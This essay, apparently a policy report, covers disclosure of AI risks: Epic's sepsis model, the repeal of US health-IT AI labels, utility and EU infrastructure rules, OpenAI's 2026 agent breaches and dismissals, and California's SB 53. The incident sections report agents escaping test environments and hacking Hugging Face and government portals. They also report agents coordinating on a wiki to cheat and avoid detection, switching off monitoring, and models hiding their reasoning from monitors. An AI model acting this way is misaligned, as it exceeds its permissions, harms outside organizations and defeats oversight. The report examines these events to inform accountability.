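| First | Outside researchers at four health systems, 2026 | 0.65–0.84 |
| Second | Epic | 0.83–0.86 |
| Second | Outside researchers at the same four systems, 2026 | 0.82–0.92 |

The range for several hospitals comes from *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The tests used different definitions of sepsis, so only the two 2026 rows can be compared directly. Still, at some hospitals the first version did about as well as Epic had claimed, while at others it did no better than guessing. Epic's figures for the second version match what outsiders found.

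The new version still raises many false alarms. At a threshold that catches 60% of cases, 13–26% of the patients it flags have sepsis, up from 7–14% with the old version. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that develops within the next 12 hours. The score that catches 60% of cases varied between hospitals, from 14 to 37 out of 100, so a hospital that copied another's settings could get very different results.

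The AUC figures also leave out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against relying on the model's score for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Wong and colleagues did not test whether the model saves lives.

Even favorable evidence about the model was hard to find. Wong and colleagues cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees as the source for the company's own accuracy figures. Unfavorable findings did not spread well either. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organizations were still using the first, four years after the Michigan study.

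### Labels for medical AI, and their withdrawal

By then a US rule required software companies to tell hospitals much more. ONC, a federal office, certifies health-record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programs, and 96% had it in 2021. Since January 2025, companies whose certified products include predictive tools have had to manage each tool's risks and give users 31 facts about it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of these facts, including who built and paid for the tool, what data it learned from, its known risks, how well it performs and how its developer validated it.

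Hospitals might have learned from such a label how Epic had tested its first sepsis model. The label would have been less useful for predicting how well the model would work in a particular hospital, since results varied so much between hospitals.

In December 2025, less than a year after the labels appeared, the office proposed to abolish them. ASTP/ONC (2025), as the office then called itself, argued that most clinicians lacked the time or training to use the labels. It had seen no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened one, or that the labels had led anyone to remove a bad algorithm or test one locally. When it adopted the rule, the office had estimated that better sepsis models alone could save up to $3 billion over ten years, but it now believed these benefits were not appearing. It also cited President Trump's January 2025 order to remove barriers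 to American leadership in AI.

Software companies also complained that the rule covered certified health records but not the many other companies that sell similar AI to hospitals. The objection is fair, and the office accepted it, but it could equally support extending the rule to those companies. The office replied that it lacked the authority to treat them all alike.

The argument from missing evidence is weaker. Outside researchers took more than three years to publish a large test of Epic's second model, so a lack of published benefits after eleven months shows little. The office also relied on the software companies for its account of how clinicians used the labels. The companies run the screens that display the labels and could presumably have counted how often anyone opened the labels, but the office cited no such counts.

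Critics also thought the office had misjudged who the labels were for. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments opposed the removal, and that some said the labels were for the committees that choose, buy and monitor a hospital's software. The people who decide whether to switch on an alert need to know how its developer validated it, though a nurse on a night shift does not.

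In its final rule, the office dropped 14 of its 60 certification criteria, rather than the 34 it had proposed to drop, as Vaidya (2026) reported in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. It kept basic requirements for privacy, security and usability but removed the AI labels and the risk-management duty completely, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. In the rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC describes the changes as a way to reduce burdens on developers and promote innovation. The EHR Association (2026), which represents the software companies, was pleased that the office had adopted several of the association's recommendations.

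The change takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* (2026). After that, a hospital that wants the 31 facts will have to ask for them in its contract, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large hospital system may get them, but a small rural hospital has much less bargaining power and fewer people who could use them.

The Food and Drug Administration reviews some medical AI as devices, but many tools inside health records fall outside its review. Nonalgorithmic notes that the only federal safeguard left for those tools is a rule against discrimination.

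Operators can also learn from their own records. Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, is testing AI in six states to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians who reviewed the rest approved more than half of them, raising the total to 84%. Medicare pays the AI's suppliers partly from the money that denials save. It did not announce that it had sent demands to four of the six suppliers over problems such as late decisions. The public learned of the demands in October 2026, after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for the records.

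### Electricity and water in the United States

No federal rule requires a developer to tell an American power or water utility how accurate its AI is or when it is likely to fail. Utilities use predictive models to forecast demand, detect unusual sensor readings and estimate which equipment will break down next. No federal agency publishes a register of these systems, so outsiders cannot tell how many utilities use them or how much those utilities rely on them. In December 2024, Congress's auditors reviewed federal assessments of AI risk across critical infrastructure and found that none had measured both how likely a failure was and how much harm it would do.

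The most specific official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA published in December 2025 with partners in countries including Australia, Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps and generators. Manufacturers increasingly build AI into these products, so the guidance advises utilities to ask suppliers whether a product contains AI and what it does with the utility's data. It also recommends testing, human oversight and a way to keep running if the AI fails, but neither utilities nor suppliers have to follow it.

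Binding reliability standards require large power companies that buy important control systems to plan for how suppliers will tell them about breaches and known vulnerabilities. This helps with flaws that an attacker could exploit, but it does not cover a forecasting model that performs badly in unusual weather.

A utility's duty to report to the government depends mostly on the outcome. Power companies must tell the Department of Energy about major disturbances, such as a loss of service to more than 50,000 customers for an hour or longer. A water utility must quickly warn its customers and its regulator of contamination that could make people ill immediately. Officials would therefore hear about a serious failure whether or not AI was involved, but they would depend on the utility to trace the failure to the AI, and the utility would depend on its supplier. They might never hear about an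 error that an employee corrected before it caused harm.

A broader law that Congress passed in 2022 will require operators of critical infrastructure to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. These duties depend on a final rule from CISA. The agency proposed a rule in April 2024, missed its October 2025 deadline for the final version and moved its target to May 2026. The law covers intrusions and other unauthorized interference, so it would not require a report if an AI system that nobody had tampered with gave an operator bad advice.

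Water utilities face lighter duties than large power companies. Those that serve more than 3,300 people must assess their risks, including risks to their automated systems, every five years. They must certify this to the Environmental Protection Agency, but they don't have to submit the assessment. In March 2023 the agency told states to add cybersecurity to their regular inspections of water systems. Three states and two associations of water utilities challenged the instruction in court, and the agency withdrew it that October.

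These gaps in what utilities and their suppliers have to disclose are not evidence that AI has caused a blackout or contaminated a water supply.

### The European Union's rules for infrastructure

The EU's AI Act goes much further for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include AI used as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, such as a system that monitors water pressure to prevent accidents. An ordinary demand-forecasting system would probably not qualify, even if a utility relied on it every day.

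The developer of a high-risk system must give the operator instructions that state the system's purpose and accuracy, the known circumstances in which it could be dangerous, and the human oversight it needs. The operator must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and inform the developer and the authorities of any serious incident. The developer must file its own report, normally within 15 days, but within two days if the incident has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure.

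The public will learn much less than the operators. Most high-risk systems outside regulated products go into an EU-wide database that is mostly public, but those in critical infrastructure go into national registers instead. Public bodies and some companies must assess how certain high-risk systems could affect people's fundamental rights, but the act exempts infrastructure systems. Security is a plausible reason for both exceptions, since a list of the AI systems that protect a country's water supply would help an attacker.

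These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. The EU's "digital omnibus" amendments move the start to December 2, 2027 for infrastructure systems, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The act's rules for general-purpose models follow a different timetable.

### When secrecy is justified

Suppliers often answer requests for information by claiming that the information is a trade secret. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that regulators and courts should not take such claims at face value. A principal-agent problem arises when someone who is supposed to act for others can serve their own interests instead, because the others cannot see what they do. Cofone and Strandburg regard those who develop or use algorithms to make decisions about people as agents of the public, at least to some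 degree. A company can claim trade secrecy to protect a real invention, or to hide bias, poor quality or a lack of effort.

Cofone and Strandburg's solution begins with an algorithm's error profile, their term for how often it is wrong, in which direction, and for which groups of people. A company can usually publish this without revealing how the system works. If errors fall much more heavily on some groups, or lean strongly toward one kind of outcome, Cofone and Strandburg would presume that the company must disclose more, but would let it try to justify the pattern. If it failed, a regulator or court could order further disclosure in stages, beginning with facts such as the characteristics of the training data.

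A simple example would be a lender's algorithm that wrongly rejected many good applicants but almost never approved a bad one. Those errors protect the lender's money but harm good applicants. They might have an innocent explanation, but the lender is the one who can supply it.

The sepsis model is a harder case. At Michigan, the first version missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and raised false alarms for 17% of the others. A hospital can change the balance between misses and false alarms by moving the alert threshold, so the imbalance reveals little about the developer's motives. Wong and colleagues checked the second version and found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those that followed from how common sepsis was in each group. Publishing error rates would not have settled the dispute over the first version, because Epic and the Michigan researchers disagreed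 about which patients had sepsis. An error profile is informative only after someone independent has defined what counts as an error.

The test would be even weaker for power and water. It works best for systems that make many similar decisions about people, such as those on loans or job applications, because mistakes accumulate quickly enough to form a pattern. A system that helps prevent a rare grid failure might have a perfect record for years before it fails. An operator of such a system needs to know how the developer tested it under extreme conditions.

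Secrecy does have benefits. Companies have less reason to innovate if rivals can copy their work immediately, and people who know exactly how an algorithm works can sometimes manipulate it, which wastes their effort and makes its decisions worse. Cofone and Strandburg accept that disclosure can cause both problems. A detailed account of when an infrastructure model fails to detect trouble could also help a saboteur.

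These are strong reasons not to publish everything, but much weaker reasons to keep information from the hospital or utility that depends on the system. Hospitals and utilities can sign confidentiality agreements and already hold plenty of sensitive information. Cofone and Strandburg stress that disclosure can be partial and can differ by audience. A regulator could see a model's test results and known failures, an operator could also get what it needs to check the model on its own data, and the public could get the error rates.

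## OpenAI's agent incidents of 2026 and the dismissal of three safety researchers

Unlike a hospital, which can test a supplier's sepsis model on its own patients, outsiders cannot test a model that a frontier developer has not released, so they depend on what the company and its employees tell them. An AI agent is a program in which a model carries out a task in many steps with little supervision. In 2026, agents at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, got out of the company's test environments and interfered with other organizations' computers. The public often first heard about these incidents from someone other than OpenAI. In 2024, the company had been in a dispute over what former employees could say.

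### The exit agreements of 2024

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and to keep the promise secret. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in OpenAI that they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned in April because he no longer trusted OpenAI to develop advanced AI responsibly, refused to sign. He believed that refusing would cost him about 85% of his family's net worth.

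Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the threat. Vox then published corporate documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take equity back. His signature does not prove that he knew, because executives sign many documents without reading every clause. Before the end of May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and it released most of them from the promise. But the threat could deter former employees from talking to reporters even if OpenAI never carried it out, because they could not know that it wouldn't.

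In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and that ordinary whistleblower laws help little because they focus on illegal acts, while much of what worried the signers was legal. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, to let employees report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organization, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against employees who go public after other channels have failed.

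A second dispute followed in July, when insiders complained that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with regulators, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* OpenAI denied trying to prevent such reports, and in October 2024 it became the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy. Transformer found that the policy offered few specific protections and noted that reports go through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff at will, and those dismissed may lose large future payouts. The 2024 changes therefore helped former employees more than current ones.

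### Who disclosed the incidents of 2026

| Target | When it happened | When OpenAI knew | First public disclosure | Time until the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20, by its own account | Hugging Face, July 16; OpenAI named its agents as the cause on July 21 | 3–5 days for the breach, 8–10 for OpenAI's role |
| German wiki | From May | Weeks before September 4, according to two insiders | Outside researchers and Reuters, September 4 | More than three months |
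| Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | By September 10, when it told the agency | Australian government, about September 23 | About 14 weeks |
| US government websites | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear; in the press by September 25 | Unclear |

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's agents attacked it while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that the agents ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

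OpenAI's best defense is how quickly it acted once it suspected its own agents. According to its August 26 technical report, OpenAI staff contacted Hugging Face on July 17 only as a worried customer. An alert on July 19 led them to evidence on July 20 that OpenAI's agents might be responsible. They told Hugging Face that day and the public on July 21. These dates come from OpenAI, but Hugging Face took part in the exchange and could have contradicted them.

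The Record noted that OpenAI's first announcement did not say what data the agent had accessed or how long it had access before anyone noticed. A company may not have those answers one day after learning of a breach, and OpenAI supplied many of them later. At the end of July, it disclosed that the agent had also accessed four other services (Abdullahi, 2026, *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*). In early August, it told a security conference that the agents had been leaving one another messages. It did not describe the warnings it had received before the breach until August 26, five weeks after its first announcement.

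### Warnings that did not reach the right people

According to OpenAI, an internal team saw an agent using the message board around May 26, and also saw agents accessing the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The on-call staff traced the activity to agents in a cybersecurity test and advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5, after a second alarm, responders discovered that agents had taken over an internal system, and they shut it down. OpenAI made some fixes and resumed this kind of testing on July 7, but the agents were back on the internet a day later.

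The responders on June 27 had identified the message board, but according to the report, the leaders in charge of detecting and handling incidents still did not know on July 5 and 6 that it existed or why it mattered. This resembles the structural secrecy that Vaughan described at NASA. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

An innocent explanation is plausible. People who test a model's ability to hack expect to see it hacking, so they can easily dismiss an alarm during the test. Sabin reports that on July 19 the agents also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. Managers who understood the danger would be unlikely to have left their own systems exposed. OpenAI's technical account does not establish whether anyone felt pressure to resume the tests quickly. Facts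 of this kind emerged from emails at Boeing and from testimony at TEPCO. In August Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the breach, and other states' attorneys general asked the company to preserve its documents, so some of these records may yet become public.

OpenAI's decision to run the tests without its usual safeguards is harder to assess. It had turned them off to measure the models' full capabilities, which is a sensible aim. But when the company later ran its automatic review system on a sample of the agents' records, the system flagged many dangerous actions. Software that only watches an agent would presumably have distorted the measurement much less than software that blocks it, so OpenAI could probably have had this warning in July without affecting the test much.

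OpenAI asked two nonprofit evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behavior. Their 91-page analysis appeared on the same day as OpenAI's own report, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) linked to METR's account of it. The evaluators focused on how the agents had worked together. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that they did not examine the earlier warnings because OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. That week included most of the important events in the attack, but not the alarms of May, June and July 5 or the days when OpenAI was deciding what to tell people. The public has only OpenAI's own account of those periods. OpenAI did volunteer facts that embarrassed it, including the decision of June 27, though by then it was also facing a subpoena.

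### The German website

Outsiders discovered the next incident. In late August, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, an AI researcher, were searching the internet for signs of unauthorized agents. They found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German site for programmers that anyone can edit. The agents had turned the site into a message board for sharing ways to cheat on tasks and avoid detection. The activity began in May, and the site's moderator started deleting the pages in June, according to Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026).

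About half the agents had given themselves names that suggested a link to OpenAI. Server logs showed that much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees had visited the site repeatedly after the episode. This evidence alone would not be conclusive, but two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the agents were OpenAI's. They also said that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face breach.

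Four people told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators wanted to look more closely at a broader pattern of agent activity, and that colleagues, including legal advisers, resisted. If the sources are right, this was strategic ignorance, since a wider search would probably have turned up more incidents for OpenAI to explain. A spokesperson called the claim about the legal team false. The sources are anonymous and the records are private, so outsiders cannot tell who is right.

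The spokesperson also said that the activity in Germany had nothing to do with Hugging Face and did not belong in a report on that breach. This is a reasonable argument for leaving it out, although OpenAI did include another episode from May that involved Hugging Face's website but that it described as part of an unrelated project. The argument does little to justify OpenAI's failure to announce the German incident separately or tell the site's moderator, who had been clearing up after the agents. A few days after the story appeared, Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026) reported that the company had admitted its incident reporting needed to improve.

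### Government websites in Australia and the United States

On June 18, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible, 84 days later, on September 10 (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*). The Australian government made the breach public about two weeks after that. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the model opened both public and non-public files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached any individual's records.

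Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). But *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026) said that the company itself had not known about the breach for months. If OpenAI found the breach in early September, it told the agency fairly promptly, and its failure was not noticing what its agents were doing. If it found the breach in July, while searching its records after the Hugging Face attack, it stayed silent for weeks. OpenAI was not responsible for the whole delay, though. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) drew on emails and texts that showed delays and worries in Canberra too.

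Much less is clear about the US government's websites. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by Karl Koch of the AI Whistleblowing Initiative and two co-authors, lists them among the agents' targets and cites a *New York Times* story from September 25. The commentary does not give the date of the intrusion or of OpenAI's discovery, so we cannot tell from this case whether the company was slow.

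Koch and his co-authors campaign for whistleblowers, and they present the incidents as a pattern of concealment. Their facts about the German website match Reuters' reporting. They are also right that OpenAI spoke about the Hugging Face breach only after Hugging Face did, but they leave out that OpenAI, by its own account, had connected its agents to the breach only the day before. They quote a social media post by Pat Ryan, a member of Congress, that accused OpenAI of "refusing to tell" lawmakers about other incidents. They also quote Altman's comment on the delays: "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

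### The three dismissals

Around October 1, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A few days earlier, its president, Greg Brockman, had signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

OpenAI said that a thorough investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It did not say publicly what information they had mishandled. Early press reports suggested that some of it may have gone to an outside AI safety organization (Tech Times UK, 2026, *OpenAI Fires Three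 Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information*). An AI company has good reason to keep some information secret. Details of an unreleased model or an unrepaired security flaw could help a rival or an attacker, and even well-meaning employees can't decide for themselves which rules to follow.

The researchers answered in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, which they made public on October 8. They wrote that they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs. Each described a different situation:

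- Korbak had been a point of contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face breach. He said OpenAI told him it was firing him over the way he communicated with METR, without giving details. Talking to METR, he said, was his job.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before he shared it. He said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations.
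- Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could still see because of an IT error, and had reported this within minutes.

Chan's news report confirms that Korbak and Balesni gave these accounts of their work, but not that the accounts are complete. Wang's account comes secondhand from Koch's commentary. It fits poorly with the commentary's claim that OpenAI fired people for allegedly sharing information with evaluators, since opening the wrong email is different from sharing information. OpenAI may have had a separate reason for each dismissal, or one reason for all three that it has not explained.

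The two sides contradict each other less than they seem to. Korbak could have been authorized to talk to METR and still have sent it a document he was not authorized to share. Whether he did depends on what OpenAI's policy said, what he sent and what his managers had approved. It also matters whether OpenAI had tolerated similar lapses by employees who were not criticizing it, and whether its investigation began before or after METR's report appeared. OpenAI has most of this evidence but may have legal reasons not to publish it, including the researchers' privacy, so its silence does not show that the charge is false. The dismissals came soon after the accord, which is suggestive but proves little, because an investigation could already have been under way for weeks.

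Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they can make other employees more cautious about sharing information. The researchers warned that OpenAI's statements about their dismissals had weakened a culture of open disagreement, and Dent (2026), in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, highlighted the same fear. An employee briefing an outside evaluator knows that three colleagues lost their jobs over sensitive information but not which conduct OpenAI considered a violation, so the safest response is to share less. OpenAI could reduce this effect by publishing clear rules on what staff may share with evaluators, which would not require discussing anyone's case.

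Boeing's authorized representatives were in a similar position, since they were checking Boeing's plane and Boeing controlled their careers. An outside evaluator doesn't have that problem but still needs someone inside the company to answer its questions.

### How the acts fit the four information practices

Ezell and Bucknall's four categories (information generation, visibility, credibility and acknowledgment of risk) describe what happens to information, whatever the motive.

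| Act | Practice | How well an innocent explanation fits |
|---|---|---|
| Tying vested equity to a promise not to criticize OpenAI | Visibility | Poorly, since the promise existed to prevent criticism |
| Letting the test continue on June 27 | Generation | Well, since hacking was what the test was for |
| Limiting METR and Redwood to July 7–13 | Generation | Fairly well, since OpenAI published the earlier warnings itself |
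| Resisting a wider investigation, as four people alleged | Generation | Unclear; OpenAI denies that its lawyers discouraged it |
| Leaving details out of the July 21 announcement | Acknowledgment | Well, since OpenAI had known for a day |
| Keeping the German incident quiet for weeks | Visibility | Poorly, if the insiders are right about when OpenAI knew |
| Telling Australia after 84 days | Visibility | Depends on when OpenAI found the breach |
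| Dismissing the three researchers | Visibility | Unclear without the evidence behind the charge |

None of these acts clearly belongs under credibility. OpenAI disputed particular claims, but it did not try to persuade the public that the breaches were imaginary or, as tobacco companies had done, that the science was unsettled. The two acts that are hardest to explain innocently both restricted what outsiders could learn from people who already had information, so better tests would not have helped in either case.

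### Anthropic's disclosure and the employees who spoke to Axios

Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, had similar incidents. In late July it disclosed that its Claude models had hacked three companies during testing, while running without the safety monitoring it uses on public versions (Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*). Meta also reported that one of its models had hacked real systems in testing. Anthropic announced its incidents itself, which compares well with OpenAI's handling of the German website. But it did so about nine days after OpenAI's announcement, when other developers had an obvious reason to check their own records and less to lose by admitting a problem that a competitor shared. It is impossible to say that Anthropic was faster without knowing when its models broke in and when its staff found out. OpenAI disclosed another escape in late September and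 paused training for the second time in three months, according to Gioino. A pause delays a company's own work, so it is better evidence of concern than a statement would be.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a November report for Axios, draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. According to these sources, the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or produced a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Researchers and employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives no longer understood how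 serious the risks were.

These people were anonymous, and not all of them worked at the two companies. Two dozen is also small compared with the companies' combined staff, and worried employees are more likely to call a reporter than contented ones. But employees who own a stake in their company often warn against their own financial interest, since they would lose money if it held back its best models. Feynman found a similar gap between working engineers and managers at NASA, although he could ask both groups for a numerical estimate of the risk.

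OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security.

One option under discussion was to keep the strongest models for internal use. That would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but it would leave outside researchers with even less to test and make them more dependent on employees willing to talk. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The restriction would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came mainly from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

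## Laws that make AI developers report danger and protect employees who do

The employees who told Axios about unreleased models had to trust a reporter to keep their names secret. Some of them have had another option since January 2026, when the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect. The law forbids frontier developers from punishing certain staff for warning the government about catastrophic risks. It also requires the companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Brookings, a think tank in Washington, describes California's approach as starting with transparency to build the evidence for later regulation.

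### What developers must publish and report

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It puts heavier duties on "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Outsiders can't easily check which companies qualify, because developers don't always publish how much computing they used. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the only publicly known frontier developers in late January 2026 were OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI counted as large.

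| What the company must produce | Which developers | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large | Review every year; publish material changes within 30 days | The public |
| Report on a new model's features and intended uses | All | On or before release | The public |
| Summary of the new model's catastrophic risk assessments | Large | On or before release | The public |
| Summary of catastrophic risks from internal use of models | Large | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | Office of Emergency Services |
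| Report of a critical safety incident | All | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| Report of an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All | 24 hours after discovery | A suitable authority, such as the police |

A company has to describe in its framework how it decides that a model's capabilities are dangerous, what it does about them, and how it uses third-party evaluators. SB 53 does not specify how strict any of this must be. But a large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own framework, fails to report an incident or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the fine. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company subject to it.

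The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or an act such as theft or murder, without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

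The duty to report incidents is narrower. It applies only if a catastrophic risk causes harm, if someone dies or is injured because a company lost control of a model or its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

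Nobody is known to have been hurt in the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, so only SB 53's deception clause could have applied. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the law had not covered the attack and that Scott Wiener, the legislator who wrote it, called this a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the attack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), and stricter rules would also bind its rivals.

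A later discovery seems closer to the deception clause. According to the state's account in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in early October 2026 that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. The public can't tell whether OpenAI filed an incident report about this, because SB 53 exempts such reports from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized summary each year, and the first is due on January 1, 2027.

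### Which employees may speak, and to whom

Any employee who works under California law may tell the government that a company has broken SB 53, for example by publishing a false statement about its safety measures. SB 53 gives the right to report a danger that breaks no law only to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The danger must be "specific and substantial" and result from a catastrophic risk, so the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, also applies. Covered employees need reasonable cause for their belief, but they don't have to be right.

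Covered employees can take a warning to the attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. How well an internal channel works depends on the managers who handle the reports. Chubu Electric had dismissed two internal complaints before a whistleblower went to the regulator.

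If a company dismisses a covered employee after a report, the employee must show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This rule would help employees in disputes like the one over the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, where the company holds most of the evidence. But it would apply only if the employee had reported to someone on the law's list, which does not include outside evaluators such as METR. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliation, although an employee can also sue for damages.

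SB 53 does not explicitly protect contractors or third-party evaluators. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, write that legislators cut protections for evaluators at the last minute, so a confidentiality agreement could stop an evaluator from telling a regulator about a grave risk. Ganz and Koch campaign on this issue, but Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, also reported that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible for protection.

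### An engineer's warning about the power grid

Suppose an engineer at a large developer in California believes that a new model, working as an agent, could break into a regional power grid's control systems and shut the grid down. The company has followed its framework and made no false statements, so the engineer has no violation to report. California itself cited the fear of rogue agents interfering with power grids when it sued OpenAI in November 2026, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026).

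SB 53 probably protects the engineer's report to the attorney general if managing such risks is part of the engineer's job, but it probably doesn't protect a colleague who works on an unrelated product and learns the same facts. Nobody knows yet exactly which employees qualify. The Institute for Law & AI thinks a broad reading could cover everyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might cover only part of the safety team. SB 53 would not protect an engineer at the power company, because a power company is not a frontier developer.

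The expected harm must also be large enough and have a cause the law covers. A blackout that would seriously injure 51 people is large enough, but one that would injure 50 is not, unless it would also do more than $1 billion in property damage. Much of the cost of a blackout is lost business, which a court might not count as property damage. The law does not cover the engineer's warning that the model will give the utility a badly wrong demand forecast, however many people might die, because the model would not be attacking the grid or escaping control.

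Few engineers could make the estimate this threshold requires. Deaths from a blackout would depend on how long it lasted, how cold it was, and whether hospitals' backup generators worked. Knowledge of the model and the grid is split between the engineer and the utility's staff, but SB 53 doesn't protect an engineer who calls the utility to ask.

How safe it is to give a warning therefore depends on who receives it. The engineer could safely take it to the attorney general, the federal Department of Energy or a manager, but not to a reporter. The list of recipients also leaves out the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own incident reports.

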